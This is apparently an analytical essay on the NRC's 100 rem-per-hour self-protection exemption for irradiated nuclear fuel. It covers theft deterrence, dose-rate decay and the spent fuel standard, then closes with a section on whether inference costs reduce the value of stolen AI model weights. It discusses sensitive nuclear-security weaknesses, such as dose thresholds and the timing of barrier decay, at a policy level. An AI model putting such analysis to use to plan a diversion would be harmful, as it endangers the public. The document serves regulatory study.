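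Leaving the rule alone was the simplest option, and many reactors had already adapted to it. But even the existing threshold conflicted with another NRC requirement, to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable. Koelling and Barts estimated that shipping used fuel at 100 rem per hour would raise staff exposure at one university reactor about a hundredfold, from 10 millirem to 1 rem. That reactor was also spending about $30,000 a year, including lost research income, to keep its fuel above the threshold. Dalnoki-Veress describes the same conflict from the security side, between minimizing the dose from the fuel for safety and maximizing it for self-protection.

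### The criticism after September 11

Lyman and Kuperman argued at a conference in November 2002 that the previous year's attacks had invalidated the assumptions behind the rules. They wrote their paper, *A Reevaluation of Physical Protection Standards for Irradiated HEU Fuel* (HEU is highly enriched uranium), for the Nuclear Control Institute, which campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons.

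In 1978 the NRC expected terrorists to work in small groups, rarely of more than six, and to avoid killing very large numbers of people, partly for fear of losing sympathy for their cause. On September 11, 2001, nineteen hijackers killed thousands of people and themselves. Lyman and Kuperman argued that in "an era of suicidal terrorists", a dose of at most a few hundred rem would not deter the theft of bomb material at all. They recalled that in 1982 Gilinsky had called the 100 rem figure "useless as a deterrent to any serious terrorist". The NRC announced a review of the figure's technical basis in 1984 but then kept the figure.

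Lyman and Kuperman wanted a radiation threshold high enough that it would very likely disable thieves before they could finish. Most research reactor fuel would fall below it, so nearly all the US research reactors that still used highly enriched uranium would need Category I protection. They accepted that the reactors could not easily afford this, and proposed that the federal government pay for better security in the meantime, in return for a firm commitment to convert the reactors to low-enriched fuel.

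This answers the NRC's worry about closing reactors better than keeping a weak threshold does, because it deals with the cost directly. Conversion also removes the highly enriched uranium that a thief would want, so it works whether or not the thief fears radiation.

Part of their objection to the exemption doesn't depend on suicidal thieves. Category II rules require a site to detect a theft and help others recover the material, but not to have an armed force that can prevent it. The NRC reasoned that a thief would have to rob several Category II sites to collect enough for a weapon, so a quick alarm after the first theft would give the others time to prepare. The radiation test puts a research reactor with a formula quantity of irradiated fuel under the same lighter rules, even though it already holds enough for a weapon in one place. The NRC's reasoning doesn't apply to such a reactor,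 and if the radiation doesn't stop a thief either, there is little reason to keep it in the lower category.

Dalnoki-Veress proposed limiting how long the fuel stays at the reactor, building on a paper he and Hansell had presented in Vienna earlier in 2009. He calculated that typical flat-plate research reactor fuel gives a dose of more than 10 gray (1,000 rad) per hour for less than five months after it leaves the core, and he suggested removing it from the site by about then, or sooner if possible. He considered 100 gray per hour a more appropriate level, which would require removing highly enriched fuel immediately.

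The five-month limit is a compromise. It shortens the period in which there is fuel to steal, but the fuel would not be self-protecting against a suicidal thief even before the deadline, because absorbing 2,500 rad at 1,000 rad per hour would take two and a half hours. Early removal also means moving the fuel while it is still very radioactive, whereas Koelling and Barts noted that the best time to ship it is when its radioactivity is lowest.

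### Fear and uncertainty

Some arguments for the old rule still hold. Most people are afraid of radiation, and a thief may not know how radioactive a particular piece of fuel is. Koelling and Barts pointed out that storage areas usually hold a mixture of recently used and older fuel, which makes the total dose hard to predict. They thought that knowing the fuel had been in a reactor in recent months could be enough to deter some groups.

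Dircks relied on the same uncertainty in the 1982 proposal. Very few people, even among a reactor's own staff, would know the dose rate of a given fuel element. The proposal would therefore have let a site meet the 100 rem threshold by averaging the dose rates of its elements, as long as no single element fell below 50 rem.

This argument is reasonable for an employee who hopes to sell stolen uranium and needs to stay healthy to enjoy the money. It is much weaker for a group planning to build a nuclear weapon. Koelling and Barts conceded that anyone clever enough to carry out the theft should also be clever enough to understand radiation and its effects, and that such groups had been less afraid of radiation than the general public.

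An attacker who is willing to die still wants to succeed, so uncertainty about the dose might deter them if it meant a serious chance of collapsing before the end. But that chance is serious only if the fuel can deliver thousands of rem during the theft. Near the threshold, where the most likely total is 100 rem or less, an attacker could badly underestimate the dose and still finish.

### Detection

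Radiation can also reveal a theft. Instruments can detect it at levels far too low to hurt anyone, and detection works equally well whether the thief is frightened, unaware of the danger or willing to die. Koelling and Barts considered exempting irradiated fuel if a site could show that moving it would set off an alarm at a security office and that an attacker could not override the alarm. They expected meeting these conditions to cost many sites several thousand dollars. The exemption would also let the fuel cool, which would reduce staff exposure and the harm a saboteur could do.

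Koelling and Barts's last option would have exempted any fuel that had produced at least 1.5 megawatt-days of heat per kilogram of uranium-235 in the previous year. Such fuel gives only about 1 to 10 rem per hour at three feet, but they thought the radiation would still help people recover the fuel after a theft. Sites would no longer have needed to measure dose rates, and only one of the twelve reactors would have had to run more than usual for its fuel to qualify.

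Despite the criticism, radiation can still help detect a theft, but that doesn't justify a threshold of 100 rem per hour. A tenth or even a hundredth of that level may be enough for detection. An alarm is also useful only if a response force arrives in time. Dircks argued that it would, because a research reactor fuel element typically holds only 100 to 200 grams of uranium-235. Stealing a formula quantity would therefore take many repeated actions, giving the force time to intervene. The thief would then still need considerable resources to recover the uranium from the fuel.

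None of this depends on the thief's fear of dying either, but it does depend on a response force that is close enough and strong enough to win. The 1982 proposal did not require armed guards on site. Lyman and Kuperman report that in 1984 NRC staff accepted that coordinated thefts close together could defeat a strategy based on early detection. The staff recommended several improvements, but the NRC adopted only a requirement to hold smaller amounts of fresh highly enriched fuel. A site that relies on detection has good reason to spend more on responding to alarms, whereas the radiation exemption allows sites to spend less.

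### Power reactor fuel

Self-protection is weakest for research reactor fuel. Its assemblies are smaller than those from power reactors, give lower doses and are easier to handle, according to *Characteristics and Dose Levels for Spent Reactor Fuels* (2007), in which Coates and Broadhead extended the Oak Ridge work to power reactors. Research reactor fuel may also be more highly enriched, which makes it more desirable to a thief. Coates and colleagues had concluded in 2005 that, at the current threshold, this fuel has no self-protection against a "committed terrorist".

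A spent fuel assembly from a power reactor is several metres long, weighs hundreds of kilograms, and is hot and radioactive. Durán and colleagues, citing the 2007 study, report that its dose rate at 0.2 metres stays near 10,000 rad per hour for ten years. Based on the Oak Ridge figure, a person at that distance would absorb an incapacitating dose in about 15 minutes.

The protection is weaker at a metre, where the dose rate falls below 10,000 rad per hour within the first decade of cooling. Durán and colleagues estimate that after 15 years of cooling, a lethal dose takes several minutes at three feet. An incapacitating dose would take five to six times as long, probably at least a quarter of an hour. The radiation is therefore a real obstacle to a suicidal attacker, but it might not stop one.

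The size and weight of the fuel are more dependable barriers than its radiation. A thief willing to accept a fatal dose still could not carry an assembly, and anyone who moved one would still have to extract the plutonium. The NRC has a reasonable case for treating such fuel as an unattractive target for theft, but much of that case does not depend on radiation. The test in section 73.6 does not measure weight or size, so it would exempt a small research reactor element and a large power reactor assembly on the same terms if both gave off more than 100 rad per hour.

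## Spent fuel that outlives its radiation barrier

An assembly from a power reactor gives a dose of more than 100 rem per hour at one metre for roughly a century after it leaves the core, but its plutonium lasts for tens of thousands of years. The United States has no permanent repository for this fuel, and planners there have had to consider storing it for up to 300 years. For most of that time, its radiation would be below the level that now exempts it from stricter guarding.

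### Why caesium sets the dose rate

Fuel a few decades old is dangerous to approach mainly because of caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30.2 years, according to a glossary from the US National Academies. Caesium-137 decays into a short-lived form of barium, which emits gamma rays that can escape the fuel and reach a person standing beside it. Isotopes with much shorter half-lives have mostly decayed by that age, and those with very long half-lives decay too slowly to add much to the dose nearby.

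Pergreffi, Padoani and Meloni (2019), of Italy's energy research agency, calculated the contents of one assembly from a pressurised water reactor. It had a burn-up of 33 megawatt-days per kilogram, meaning that each kilogram of uranium had produced that much heat. One of their calculations gives:

| Isotope | On leaving the reactor | 30 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 | 567 g | 284 g |
| Europium-154 | 11 g | 1 g |
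| Plutonium-239 | 2,510 g | 2,570 g |

After 30 years, half the caesium has decayed, but the amount of plutonium-239 has risen slightly. This is because fuel just out of the reactor contains about 60 grams of neptunium-239, which decays into plutonium-239 within days.

Shorter-lived isotopes such as europium-154 add a great deal to the dose rate at first. *Dose Rate Estimates from Irradiated Light-Water-Reactor Fuel Assemblies in Air* (Lloyd, Sheaffer and Sutcliffe, 1994) is the standard source for early dose rates. Pergreffi and colleagues report that its estimates for one class of pressurised water reactor fuel fall from about 19,800 rem per hour at one metre after a year of cooling to 788 after 50 years. This is a 25-fold fall, but the decay of caesium-137 alone would cause only a threefold one.

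Experts differ on when caesium begins to dominate the dose rate. A panel of the National Academies put it at about five years after the fuel leaves the reactor, and expected caesium to dominate until about year 100. Slides by Durán and colleagues show the dose rate following caesium's decay only after 20 to 30 years. One set of results in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Benchmark on Dose Rate Calculations for Irradiated Assembly* (2023) fits the later date better. The number of gamma rays leaving the fuel each second fell almost fivefold between 3.7 and 30 years of cooling, whereas emissions from caesium alone would have fallen by less than half. Under both accounts, the dose rate of fuel that is already 30 years old can be forecast from caesium's half-life alone.

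### How long until 100 rem per hour

If the dose rate halves every 30.2 years, the time it takes to reach a threshold depends on how many halvings separate the two:

time to threshold = half-life × log₂(starting dose rate ÷ threshold)

The base-2 logarithm is the number of times the dose rate must halve to reach the threshold. It is 1 if the dose rate starts at twice the threshold, 2 at four times, and 3 at eight times.

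*Evaluating Pu Disposition Forms Against the Standard*, part of a National Academies report from 2000, describes a typical assembly from a pressurised water reactor. The assembly weighs about 670 kilograms and, 30 years after leaving the reactor, gives about 800 rem per hour at one metre. The dose rate halves about every 30 years, so it would take about 90 more years to fall to the threshold of 100 rem per hour. The assembly would therefore reach the threshold about 120 years after it left the reactor.

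Boiling water reactors, the other common type, use smaller assemblies of about 250 kilograms. The panel put their dose rate at about 500 rem per hour, also at 30 years. A fivefold fall, to 100 rem per hour, takes another 2.3 half-lives, or 70 years, for a total of 100 years.

A higher threshold brings the date forward sharply. With the same two assemblies, the formula gives these ages:

| Threshold at one metre | Pressurised water assembly | Boiling water assembly |
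|---|---|---|
| 100 rem per hour | 120 years | 100 years |
| 200 rem per hour | 90 years | 70 years |
| 500 rem per hour | 50 years | 30 years |
| 1,000 rem per hour | 20 years | under 20 years (too early for the formula) |

Each doubling of the threshold shortens the time that fuel counts as self-protecting by one half-life, and a tenfold increase shortens it by about a century. In 2009, Borchardt thought a threshold of 1,000 rem per hour could be reasonable. Most power reactor fuel would then stop counting as self-protecting while its reactor might still be running. At 10,000 rem per hour, the level at which radiation might physically stop a thief, the fuel would lose that status within the first decade.

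Fuel that has just dropped below 100 rem per hour at one metre is still dangerous. The panel's pressurised water assembly gives about 6,500 rem per hour at its surface at 30 years old, so at 120 years it would give about 800, and a person touching it would absorb 450 rem in a little over half an hour. By 300 years the radiation would be a minor obstacle. Caesium would give only about 1.6 rem per hour at one metre, and a person would have to stay there for more than eleven days to absorb 450 rem.

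This conflicts with a more reassuring figure. In *Nonproliferation Aspects of Spent Fuel Storage and Disposition*, a review for Canada's nuclear waste organisation, Graham and Glasgow (2003) wrote that power reactor fuel stays highly radioactive for about 500 to 1,000 years, and that this was probably why nobody had quantified the radiation barrier. The fuel remains hazardous for at least that long, especially to anyone who inhales or swallows particles of it. But a thief standing next to it is exposed mainly to gamma rays, and after 500 years the caesium would have gone through more than sixteen half-lives. Longer-lived isotopes add to the dose, but not nearly enough to bring it back to 100 rem per hour.

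### Estimates between 70 and 150 years

Published estimates of when the fuel crosses the threshold range from 70 to 150 years. In their 2010 conference paper, Durán and colleagues extended the 1994 dose rates from 50 years to 200. Fuel from boiling water reactors fell below 100 rem per hour after about 100 years and fuel from pressurised water reactors after 120 to 150, close to what the formula gives for the National Academies' assemblies. Their new calculations, however, gave dose rates about half as high as the earlier figures, and their slides for the same conference give about 70 years on this basis. *Security Issues for Long-Term Storage of Used Fuel* (Durán, Wyss and Jaeger, 2011) gives 70 to 120 years for fuel with a low burn-up of 20 to 35 megawatt-days per kilogram.

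Halving the starting dose rate means that spent fuel loses its radiation barrier one half-life, or 30 years, sooner. This turns a range of 100 to 150 years into the 2011 range of 70 to 120 years. The newer estimates therefore assume the same decay but start from a lower dose rate.

About 18 years of this 30-year difference come from revisions to the factors that convert a stream of gamma rays into a dose to the body, which lowered the calculated dose by about a third. Durán and colleagues had not yet explained the other 12 years or so when they wrote.

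Pergreffi and colleagues suggested that the 1994 figures might be too high because of conservative methods typical of radiation protection. Overestimating makes sense in that field because it leads to thicker shielding and safer workers, but it is dangerous in security because it makes the barrier look stronger than it is. In 2015 the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, set up a task force to compare several computer codes with each other and with measurements on real assemblies. Until such checks settle the matter, a security planner has good reason to use the early end of the range.

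Reactor type and fuel design matter about as much as the method. For a given burn-up, the dose is roughly proportional to an assembly's initial uranium mass, which Durán and colleagues put at 220 to 490 kilograms for pressurised water reactors. On that basis, the heaviest assembly would stay above the threshold about 35 years longer than the lightest. Assemblies for boiling water reactors started with only 130 to 200 kilograms.

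Fuel with a higher burn-up also stays above the threshold for longer, because more of its atoms have split and left caesium behind. If the dose rate rises in proportion to burn-up, going from 33 to 45 megawatt-days per kilogram adds about 13 years. The first fuel to lose its self-protection will be old fuel from early reactors, because it had a low burn-up and has cooled the longest. American power reactors began discharging fuel in the late 1960s. A boiling water reactor assembly removed in 1970 would fall below the threshold around 2040 on the newer estimate, or around 2070 on the older one.

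A single date for all spent fuel would therefore be wrong for much of it. The 2011 paper describes a software tool that uses the Energy Department's inventory to estimate the dose rate of each assembly from its uranium, burn-up and discharge date. An operator or regulator can enter any threshold and see how much fuel at a given plant falls below it. The tool would make it practical to tighten protection assembly by assembly instead of waiting for a whole site to age.

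### Guarding fuel for centuries

Governments have known about the problem since at least 1980. The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study by 41 countries, found that ten years of storage would not significantly change the fuel's resistance to misuse. Graham and Glasgow report that it warned that over longer periods, buried spent fuel would become an "increasingly attractive target for diversion" as its radioactivity fell. One of the study's working groups added that storing the fuel above ground indefinitely would increase both the risk of diversion and the effort needed to guard against it.

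Most plans at the time assumed that storage would be short. It has lasted longer in the United States, partly because the government abandoned its planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The fuel stays at power plants, in pools or dry casks. According to Durán and colleagues, the NRC licensed storage sites for 20 years and extended some licences to a total of 60, while its guidance suggested planning for up to 300 years.

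At first, a site storing this fuel has little reason to plan against theft, because only sabotage is a concern while the fuel counts as self-protecting, according to slides by Durán and colleagues. Section 73.51 of the federal rules, which FindLaw reproduces, reflects this, since its goal is to prevent a loss of control that could expose people to more than a set dose of radiation. It requires many storage sites to keep fuel behind two physical barriers, with alarms, daily patrols and a link to an outside response force.

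That goal is sensible for young fuel but poor for fuel that is a century old. As the caesium decays, a saboteur can release less radioactivity, so the goal becomes easier to meet, but the plutonium also becomes easier to approach. Section 73.51 does not adjust the goal as the dose rate falls, so a site could keep meeting it for decades while theft became more plausible.

Fuel that loses the exemption could also change category abruptly. Without credit for radiation, even the National Academies' typical boiling water assembly, with about 2.5 kilograms of plutonium, would be in Category I. A similar change would occur under Energy Department rules, which define highly irradiated material by the same dose rate and require only that qualifying fuel be kept in a locked area inside a controlled property.

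Durán and colleagues concluded that planners should give no credit for self-protection when deciding how to guard fuel over such long periods. They wanted assessments based on the fuel's form and composition, and on features of the casks and sites that could make theft harder. They did not conclude that every old assembly needs Category I guarding.

This is better than relying on the exemption until it expires. Casks and buildings last for decades, and a site that designs them for sabotage alone may have to rebuild later or hire many more guards. By then, some sites will also be "orphan" sites, where the reactor has closed and only the fuel remains. The 2011 paper lists these sites as a concern, along with the question of how long any institution can be relied on to keep control. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would lighten the rules for more dry storage sites without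 changing the 100 rem test.

Durán and colleagues rate how difficult a successful attack on such a site would be, not how probable an attack is, because forecasting who might attack in a hundred years is close to impossible. Their scale has five levels, from attacks the general public could manage to those that would typically take elite or state-backed forces. They also compare storage sites with other possible targets. This approach suits a barrier that fades, because analysts can estimate how much easier an attack becomes without guessing how many people will want to try it.

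### The spent fuel standard

The main counterargument is that the plutonium has always had other protections besides radiation. Spent fuel is heavy and bulky, only about one percent of it is plutonium, and recovering that plutonium takes difficult chemistry. A thief also has to avoid detection at every stage.

The fullest account of these barriers comes from work on a different problem, how to dispose of plutonium from dismantled nuclear weapons. In 1994 a National Academies committee proposed a "spent-fuel standard", which aimed to make this plutonium roughly as hard to acquire, process and use in weapons as the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel. Leaving it more accessible would add a new risk, but making it much less accessible would gain little, because the far larger amount of plutonium in the world's spent fuel would still be there. The committee also worried that aiming higher would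 cause delays that carried risks of their own.

By 2000 the Energy Department had new designs for disposing of the plutonium, and another panel examined whether they would meet the standard. The National Academies' *Clarifying the Spent-Fuel Standard* explains that the standard covers only intrinsic barriers. The panel looked at the smallest item somebody could remove from storage, such as one fuel assembly, and ignored ordinary casks, vaults, alarms and guards. It argued that otherwise a bar of pure plutonium could meet the standard if its vault was strong enough. It also considered intrinsic barriers more reliable than guards in some places, especially Russia, and a clearer sign that a country did not intend to put the plutonium back into weapons.

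How much a barrier matters depends on who is trying to get past it. The panel considered a country taking back its own plutonium, thieves working for another state, and thieves working for a group such as a terrorist organisation. It rated the importance of each barrier against all three:

| Barrier | Country taking back its own plutonium | Theft for another state | Theft for a non-state group |
|---|---|---|---|
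| Mass and bulk | Zero to low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Dilution of the plutonium | Zero to low | High | High |
| Radiation during the theft | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Detectability of the theft | Zero to moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Difficulty of chemical separation | Low | Moderate to high | High |
| Mix of plutonium isotopes unlike that in weapons | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

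Little in the table would hinder a country that already owns the material, because it has the equipment to move the fuel, shield its workers and process the plutonium. If it acts openly, it also does not need to worry about detection.

Dilution is a more important barrier to thieves than the weight of a single item, because it determines how much material they must take in total. That total affects the size of the team, the time it needs and the chance of getting caught. The need for chemical separation hinders non-state groups more than states, because a non-state group would have to build and hide facilities that many states could manage.

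The panel rated radiation as only a moderate barrier to theft. Even the strongest radiation from spent fuel would not immediately incapacitate thieves who took modest precautions. Many thieves, or "their bosses", might not care much about the dose, because they didn't understand it or expected a reward worth the risk. Suicidal attackers are the usual worry, but someone who is unwilling to die can also plan a theft and have others take the dose.

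Three years later, Graham and Glasgow described the standard as referring to the fuel's intense gamma radiation. This was wrong, because the panel had given more weight to dilution and chemical separation than to radiation. They also wanted the standard to include a number, which would help a regulator decide when old fuel needs more guarding. The panel had considered a formula and decided against it, because strength in one barrier could offset weakness in another and the importance of each barrier depended on the thief.

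### Verdicts on four forms of plutonium

The Energy Department had two main approaches. It could mix the plutonium into reactor fuel and irradiate it, or lock it into a solid together with radioactive waste. The panel judged three versions of the first and one of the second, comparing each at ten years old with ordinary spent fuel at 30:

| Form | Mass of one item | Dose rate at one metre | Verdict |
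|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spent fuel, for comparison | 250 to 670 kg | 500 to 800 rem per hour | – |
| Mixed oxide fuel from ordinary power reactors | 250 to 670 kg | 1,000 to 1,500 rem per hour | Meets the standard |
| Mixed oxide fuel from Canadian CANDU reactors | 24 kg | about 50 rem per hour | Does not meet it |
| CANDU fuel in a welded rack | about 1,000 kg | about 700 rem per hour | Marginal |
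| Plutonium ceramic in a canister of radioactive glass | about 2,500 kg | about 500 rem per hour | Depends on further tests |

Mixed oxide fuel from ordinary reactors contains two to four times as much plutonium as normal spent fuel, which makes it more rewarding to steal. The panel accepted it because its stronger radiation makes theft easier to detect and later processing more hazardous. The ordinary CANDU assembly failed mainly because it is small. Its radiation was also below the NRC's self-protection threshold when it was only ten years old, and no other barrier made up for these weaknesses. Joining 40 slightly modified assemblies in a rack solved the problem of their low weight, but thieves might be able to separate them, so the panel described this version as a close call.

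The canister was the hardest case. The department planned to seal plutonium in ceramic discs and surround them with glass containing caesium-137 from old weapons waste. Disposing of 50 tonnes of plutonium would have taken 1,701 canisters, each several times heavier than a fuel assembly and emitting comparable radiation. But the plutonium and caesium would have been in separate parts of the canister, not mixed together as they are in spent fuel. Experts at two national laboratories disagreed about whether thieves could exploit this separation, and the panel asked for tests before it would approve the design. It also wanted the department to study additives that would make processing the plutonium easier to detect.

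Even the canister's radiation was uncertain. A process for extracting caesium from the waste had failed, and the replacement was not expected before about 2010. The National Academies panel warned that the canister would no longer match spent fuel if it held less caesium than planned. Spent fuel becomes radioactive in the reactor, but the canister's radiation barrier had to be added and could be weaker than designed.

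All of these forms rely on caesium-137, so their radiation would fade at about the same rate as that of the fuel they were meant to match. A canister at 500 rem per hour would fall below 100 after about 70 years. The 1994 committee noted in a footnote that spent fuel becomes more accessible with time, and proposed comparing the weapon plutonium with fuel 20 to 30 years old. A form can therefore keep meeting the standard while both it and the ordinary fuel become easier to steal.

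### How much the other barriers add

The reply that radiation is one barrier among several is partly right for old fuel. A 120-year-old assembly is as heavy as it was when it left the reactor, and its plutonium is nearly as dilute. The National Academies judged in *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006) that removing an assembly from a pool or cask would be extremely difficult in almost any terrorist attack. They were considering theft to spread radioactivity rather than to make a nuclear weapon, but an assembly is just as hard to move in either case. Durán and colleagues planned to supplement the radiation test for long-term storage with the barriers in the spent fuel standard.

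The other barriers partly depend on radiation, though. Chemical separation is harder when the workers need heavy shielding. The heat and radiation that could reveal a stolen assembly also come largely from fission products, so they weaken along with the dose. As the caesium decays, several of the barriers in the panel's table therefore weaken somewhat together. Dilution may not be much of a barrier to a group that wants only a small amount of plutonium, since a single assembly already contains more than the Category I quantity.

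Specialists have also disagreed about how effective the remaining barriers are. The abstract of *Dose Rate Estimates from Irradiated Light-Water-Reactor Fuel Assemblies in Air* disputes the common view that spent fuel is too radioactive to move or process without specialised facilities. It argues that a small group willing to accept substantial but not lethal doses could obtain plutonium from fuel that had cooled for only several years. If that is right, the radiation and the chemical processing are both weaker barriers than the rules have assumed, even for fairly young fuel.

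The spent fuel standard does not establish whether spent fuel is hard enough to steal, because it only tests whether another form of plutonium is about as hard to steal and use as spent fuel. The National Academies panel did not consider typical spent fuel adequately "self protecting", even with all its intrinsic barriers taken together. It wanted guards and other safeguards to become stronger over time as the radiation faded and the technology for handling the fuel spread. The panel did think that thieves would prefer plutonium already separated from spent fuel for some years to come. That preference gives governments time to prepare, but it protects spent fuel less as they secure or dispose of the separated plutonium.

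The panel's eventual answer was a monitored repository deep underground. The 1980 evaluation had reached a similar view, because digging fuel out of a sealed repository would take massive mining equipment and a large workforce, which even light surveillance would detect. Burial would replace the fading radiation barrier with rock, which lasts far longer than the radiation from caesium. In 2007 the NRC proposed new security rules for a repository at Yucca Mountain. It dropped them in February 2026, citing the time that had passed and a change in its priorities, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026).

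## The argument that running costs make stolen weights less valuable

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has argued that the computing power needed to run a stolen AI model may reduce the value of the theft. His argument depends on a change in how AI companies improve their models. For years they mainly used more computing power in training. Since 2024 they have also got better answers by letting trained models reason for longer, which takes more computing power every time someone uses them. If most future improvement comes from longer reasoning, a thief who copies the weights would have to pay for that extra computing power to get much of the benefit.

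### Ord's argument

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem in a long hidden text before it answers. OpenAI published a chart showing that o1's scores on a hard mathematics test rose when more computing power was used for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and feedback, or for answering each question. Soon afterwards, news reports suggested that training models much larger than GPT-4 had brought the leading companies only modest gains.

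Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers what would follow if companies now put most of their extra computing power into inference. He cites an estimate that ten times more inference improves performance about as much as three to ten times more training. Each can substitute for the other up to a point, but someone has to pay for the extra inference on every task, while a company pays for training only once.

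In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord imagined a model two generations beyond GPT-4, with each generation needing a hundred times more computing power than the last. The model might cost a dollar an hour to run if the improvement came from training, but $10,000 an hour for the same work if it all came from inference.

Ord considers a scenario in which training levels off at about the standard of GPT-5 while the inference used on each task grows a hundredfold. A thief who stole the weights would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for inference, which would make up most of the total cost of using the model on a large scale. Stealing the weights would therefore save relatively little, and Ord concludes that it would become "much less appealing".

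In the interview, Ord calls this "bring your own compute". Under the older pattern, the weights contained the results of a huge amount of computation that the developer had already paid for. Under the newer one, anyone who downloads the weights legally or steals them has to supply much of the computation.

Ord has become more cautious about the conclusion. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier version published by the research group Forethought in February 2025, said that rapid growth in inference would "lower" the importance of securing weights. The October version changed this to "somewhat lower" and added "somewhat" to the section heading. The February version also argued that stolen weights lose value as training gets cheaper, a point the later version leaves out. It said that the cost of training a model of a given standard falls about fourfold a year. At that rate,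 a theft that saves a billion dollars today would save about $60 million if the thief waited two years.

The October version also adds an exception for a thief who wants excellent performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information needed for chemical or biological weapons, because the total bill then stays small. Growth in inference could even make this misuse easier, because more models could reach the necessary standard if someone spent enough on each answer. A developer might then have to guard models it had previously considered too weak to be dangerous.

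### What the thief saves

The scenario comes down to a fraction. Let *T* be what it would cost the thief to train an equivalent model, and *I* what the thief will spend on running it. The share of the total that theft saves is:

*T* ÷ (*T* + *I*)

Suppose that training would cost $1 billion:

| Thief's spending on inference | Total without theft | Share saved by theft |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1.001 billion | 99.9% |
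| $100 million | $1.1 billion | 91% |
| $1 billion | $2 billion | 50% |
| $10 billion | $11 billion | 9% |
| $100 billion | $101 billion | 1% |

A hundredfold rise in inference costs moves a user from the third row of the table to the last, so the share saved drops from half to about one percent. This calculation illustrates Ord's argument, and the arithmetic is correct.

But the thief saves $1 billion in every row. A company planning to spend $100 billion on inference might not risk a crime to cut its costs by one percent, though a government might well think $1 billion worth a hacking operation. The argument shows that stolen weights would become a smaller part of what a large operation needs, but not that they would be worth less in dollars. To show that, Ord needs the point from February about training getting cheaper.

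The inference cost also depends on how much the thief chooses to use the model. A company serving millions of customers may spend billions on running its model, but a thief can keep to the level of use in the first row of the table. *T* is a relevant price only for groups that could train the model themselves. A group without the data, methods or staff could not train it even with a billion dollars, so theft may give it something it could not otherwise buy.

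### The entry cost

The entry cost depends mainly on how much memory the weights fill, and that depends on how precisely the software stores each number:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often train models at 16 bits and then run them at 8 or 4, a step called quantization. It resembles rounding, and usually costs a little accuracy. For a model with a trillion parameters, the table compares the memory needed with two of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the H200 with 141 gigabytes and the newer B300 with up to 288:

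| Precision | Memory for the weights | H200 chips needed | B300 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 15 | 7 |
| 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 8 | 4 |
| 4 bits | 500 GB | 4 | 2 |

These are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and long reasoning takes more of it. These servers usually hold eight GPUs, so a trillion-parameter model needs two H200 servers at 16 bits or one at 8 bits. A single B300 server can just about hold the model at 16 bits.

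If one GPU with its share of the server costs about $50,000, the chips in the table would cost between $100,000 and $750,000. Even at ten times that price, they would cost less than one percent of a billion-dollar training run.

Most individuals could not afford this sum, but a company, a well-funded criminal group or almost any state could. The hardware cost rises in proportion to the size of the model, so one with ten trillion parameters at 8 bits would need 71 H200 chips, or nine servers. Longer reasoning raises the hardware cost much less, since the same chips can run for longer. Ord's hundredfold growth in inference would therefore mostly raise the running cost and leave the hardware cost roughly unchanged.

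### The running cost

The running cost is the number of tokens multiplied by the cost of each. RAND's 2024 ceiling of half a cent per thousand tokens comes to $5 per million. (The study also converts this to $0.0065 per word, which is a thousand times too high and should be per thousand words.) Prices vary widely between models and have changed a lot since then, but $5 is a convenient figure for seeing how the cost grows:

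| Use | Tokens | Cost at $5 per million |
|---|---|---|
| One task with brief reasoning | 10,000 | 5 cents |
| The same task with 100 times more reasoning | 1 million | $5 |
| A thousand tasks at that length | 1 billion | $5,000 |
| One copy writing 50 tokens a second for a year | 1.6 billion | $7,900 |
| A million copies doing the same | 1,600 trillion | $7.9 billion |

The cost rises more than a hundred-billionfold between the first row and the last, though the weights are the same. Running one copy all year costs less than a second-hand car, but running a million costs more than almost any organisation could pay. AI companies have in mind copies on that larger scale. Ord quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could later run "millions" of copies of it. If each task needed a hundred times as much inference, the same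 chips could do only one percent as many tasks.

For a thief who uses the model very little, the entry cost is the larger expense. The price of $5 per million tokens assumes that many users keep the hardware busy. A thief who spent $500,000 on servers and ran one copy for a year would pay over $300 per million tokens for the hardware alone, about 60 times as much. That would probably not deter someone who wanted a few thousand good answers and had no other way to get them.

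Running costs are therefore a serious obstacle for a thief who wants to replace a large workforce or compete with the developer for customers, but a trivial one for a thief who only wants to ask the model a few hard questions. A state that wants to run the model on a large scale but cannot buy enough chips faces a tighter limit, because spending more may not get it the chips.

### Whether training has levelled off

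Ord's scenario requires training to stop adding much to what a model can do. In February 2025 Forethought placed this supposed plateau at about the level of GPT-4, and by October Ord had placed it at about GPT-5. The change suggests caution about where training will stop helping, but it doesn't refute the argument, since some of the difference between those models could be due to longer reasoning.

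The research group Epoch AI had estimated that the computing power used for the main stage of training grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. The rate seemed to have fallen by late 2025, but it was unclear by how much. The best sign of a plateau came from xAI's Grok 4. The company reportedly used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for the main stage. In Ord's view this brought no significant improvement, but he called the evidence inconclusive.

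More recent data count against the premise. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares many models' benchmark scores with the computing power used to train them and the number of tokens they used. Models trained with more computing power scored higher at any given number of tokens. Newer models also scored higher than older ones that used as many tokens, so the improvement did not come only from longer reasoning.

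The best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations used 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Those trained with a tenth as many operations used 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.

Models with more training also tend to be newer and better designed, so some of the apparent effect of computing power in this kind of comparison may be due to better methods. A cleaner test compares two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one had nine times as much training and scored higher at every length of reasoning. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token. On another test, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more.

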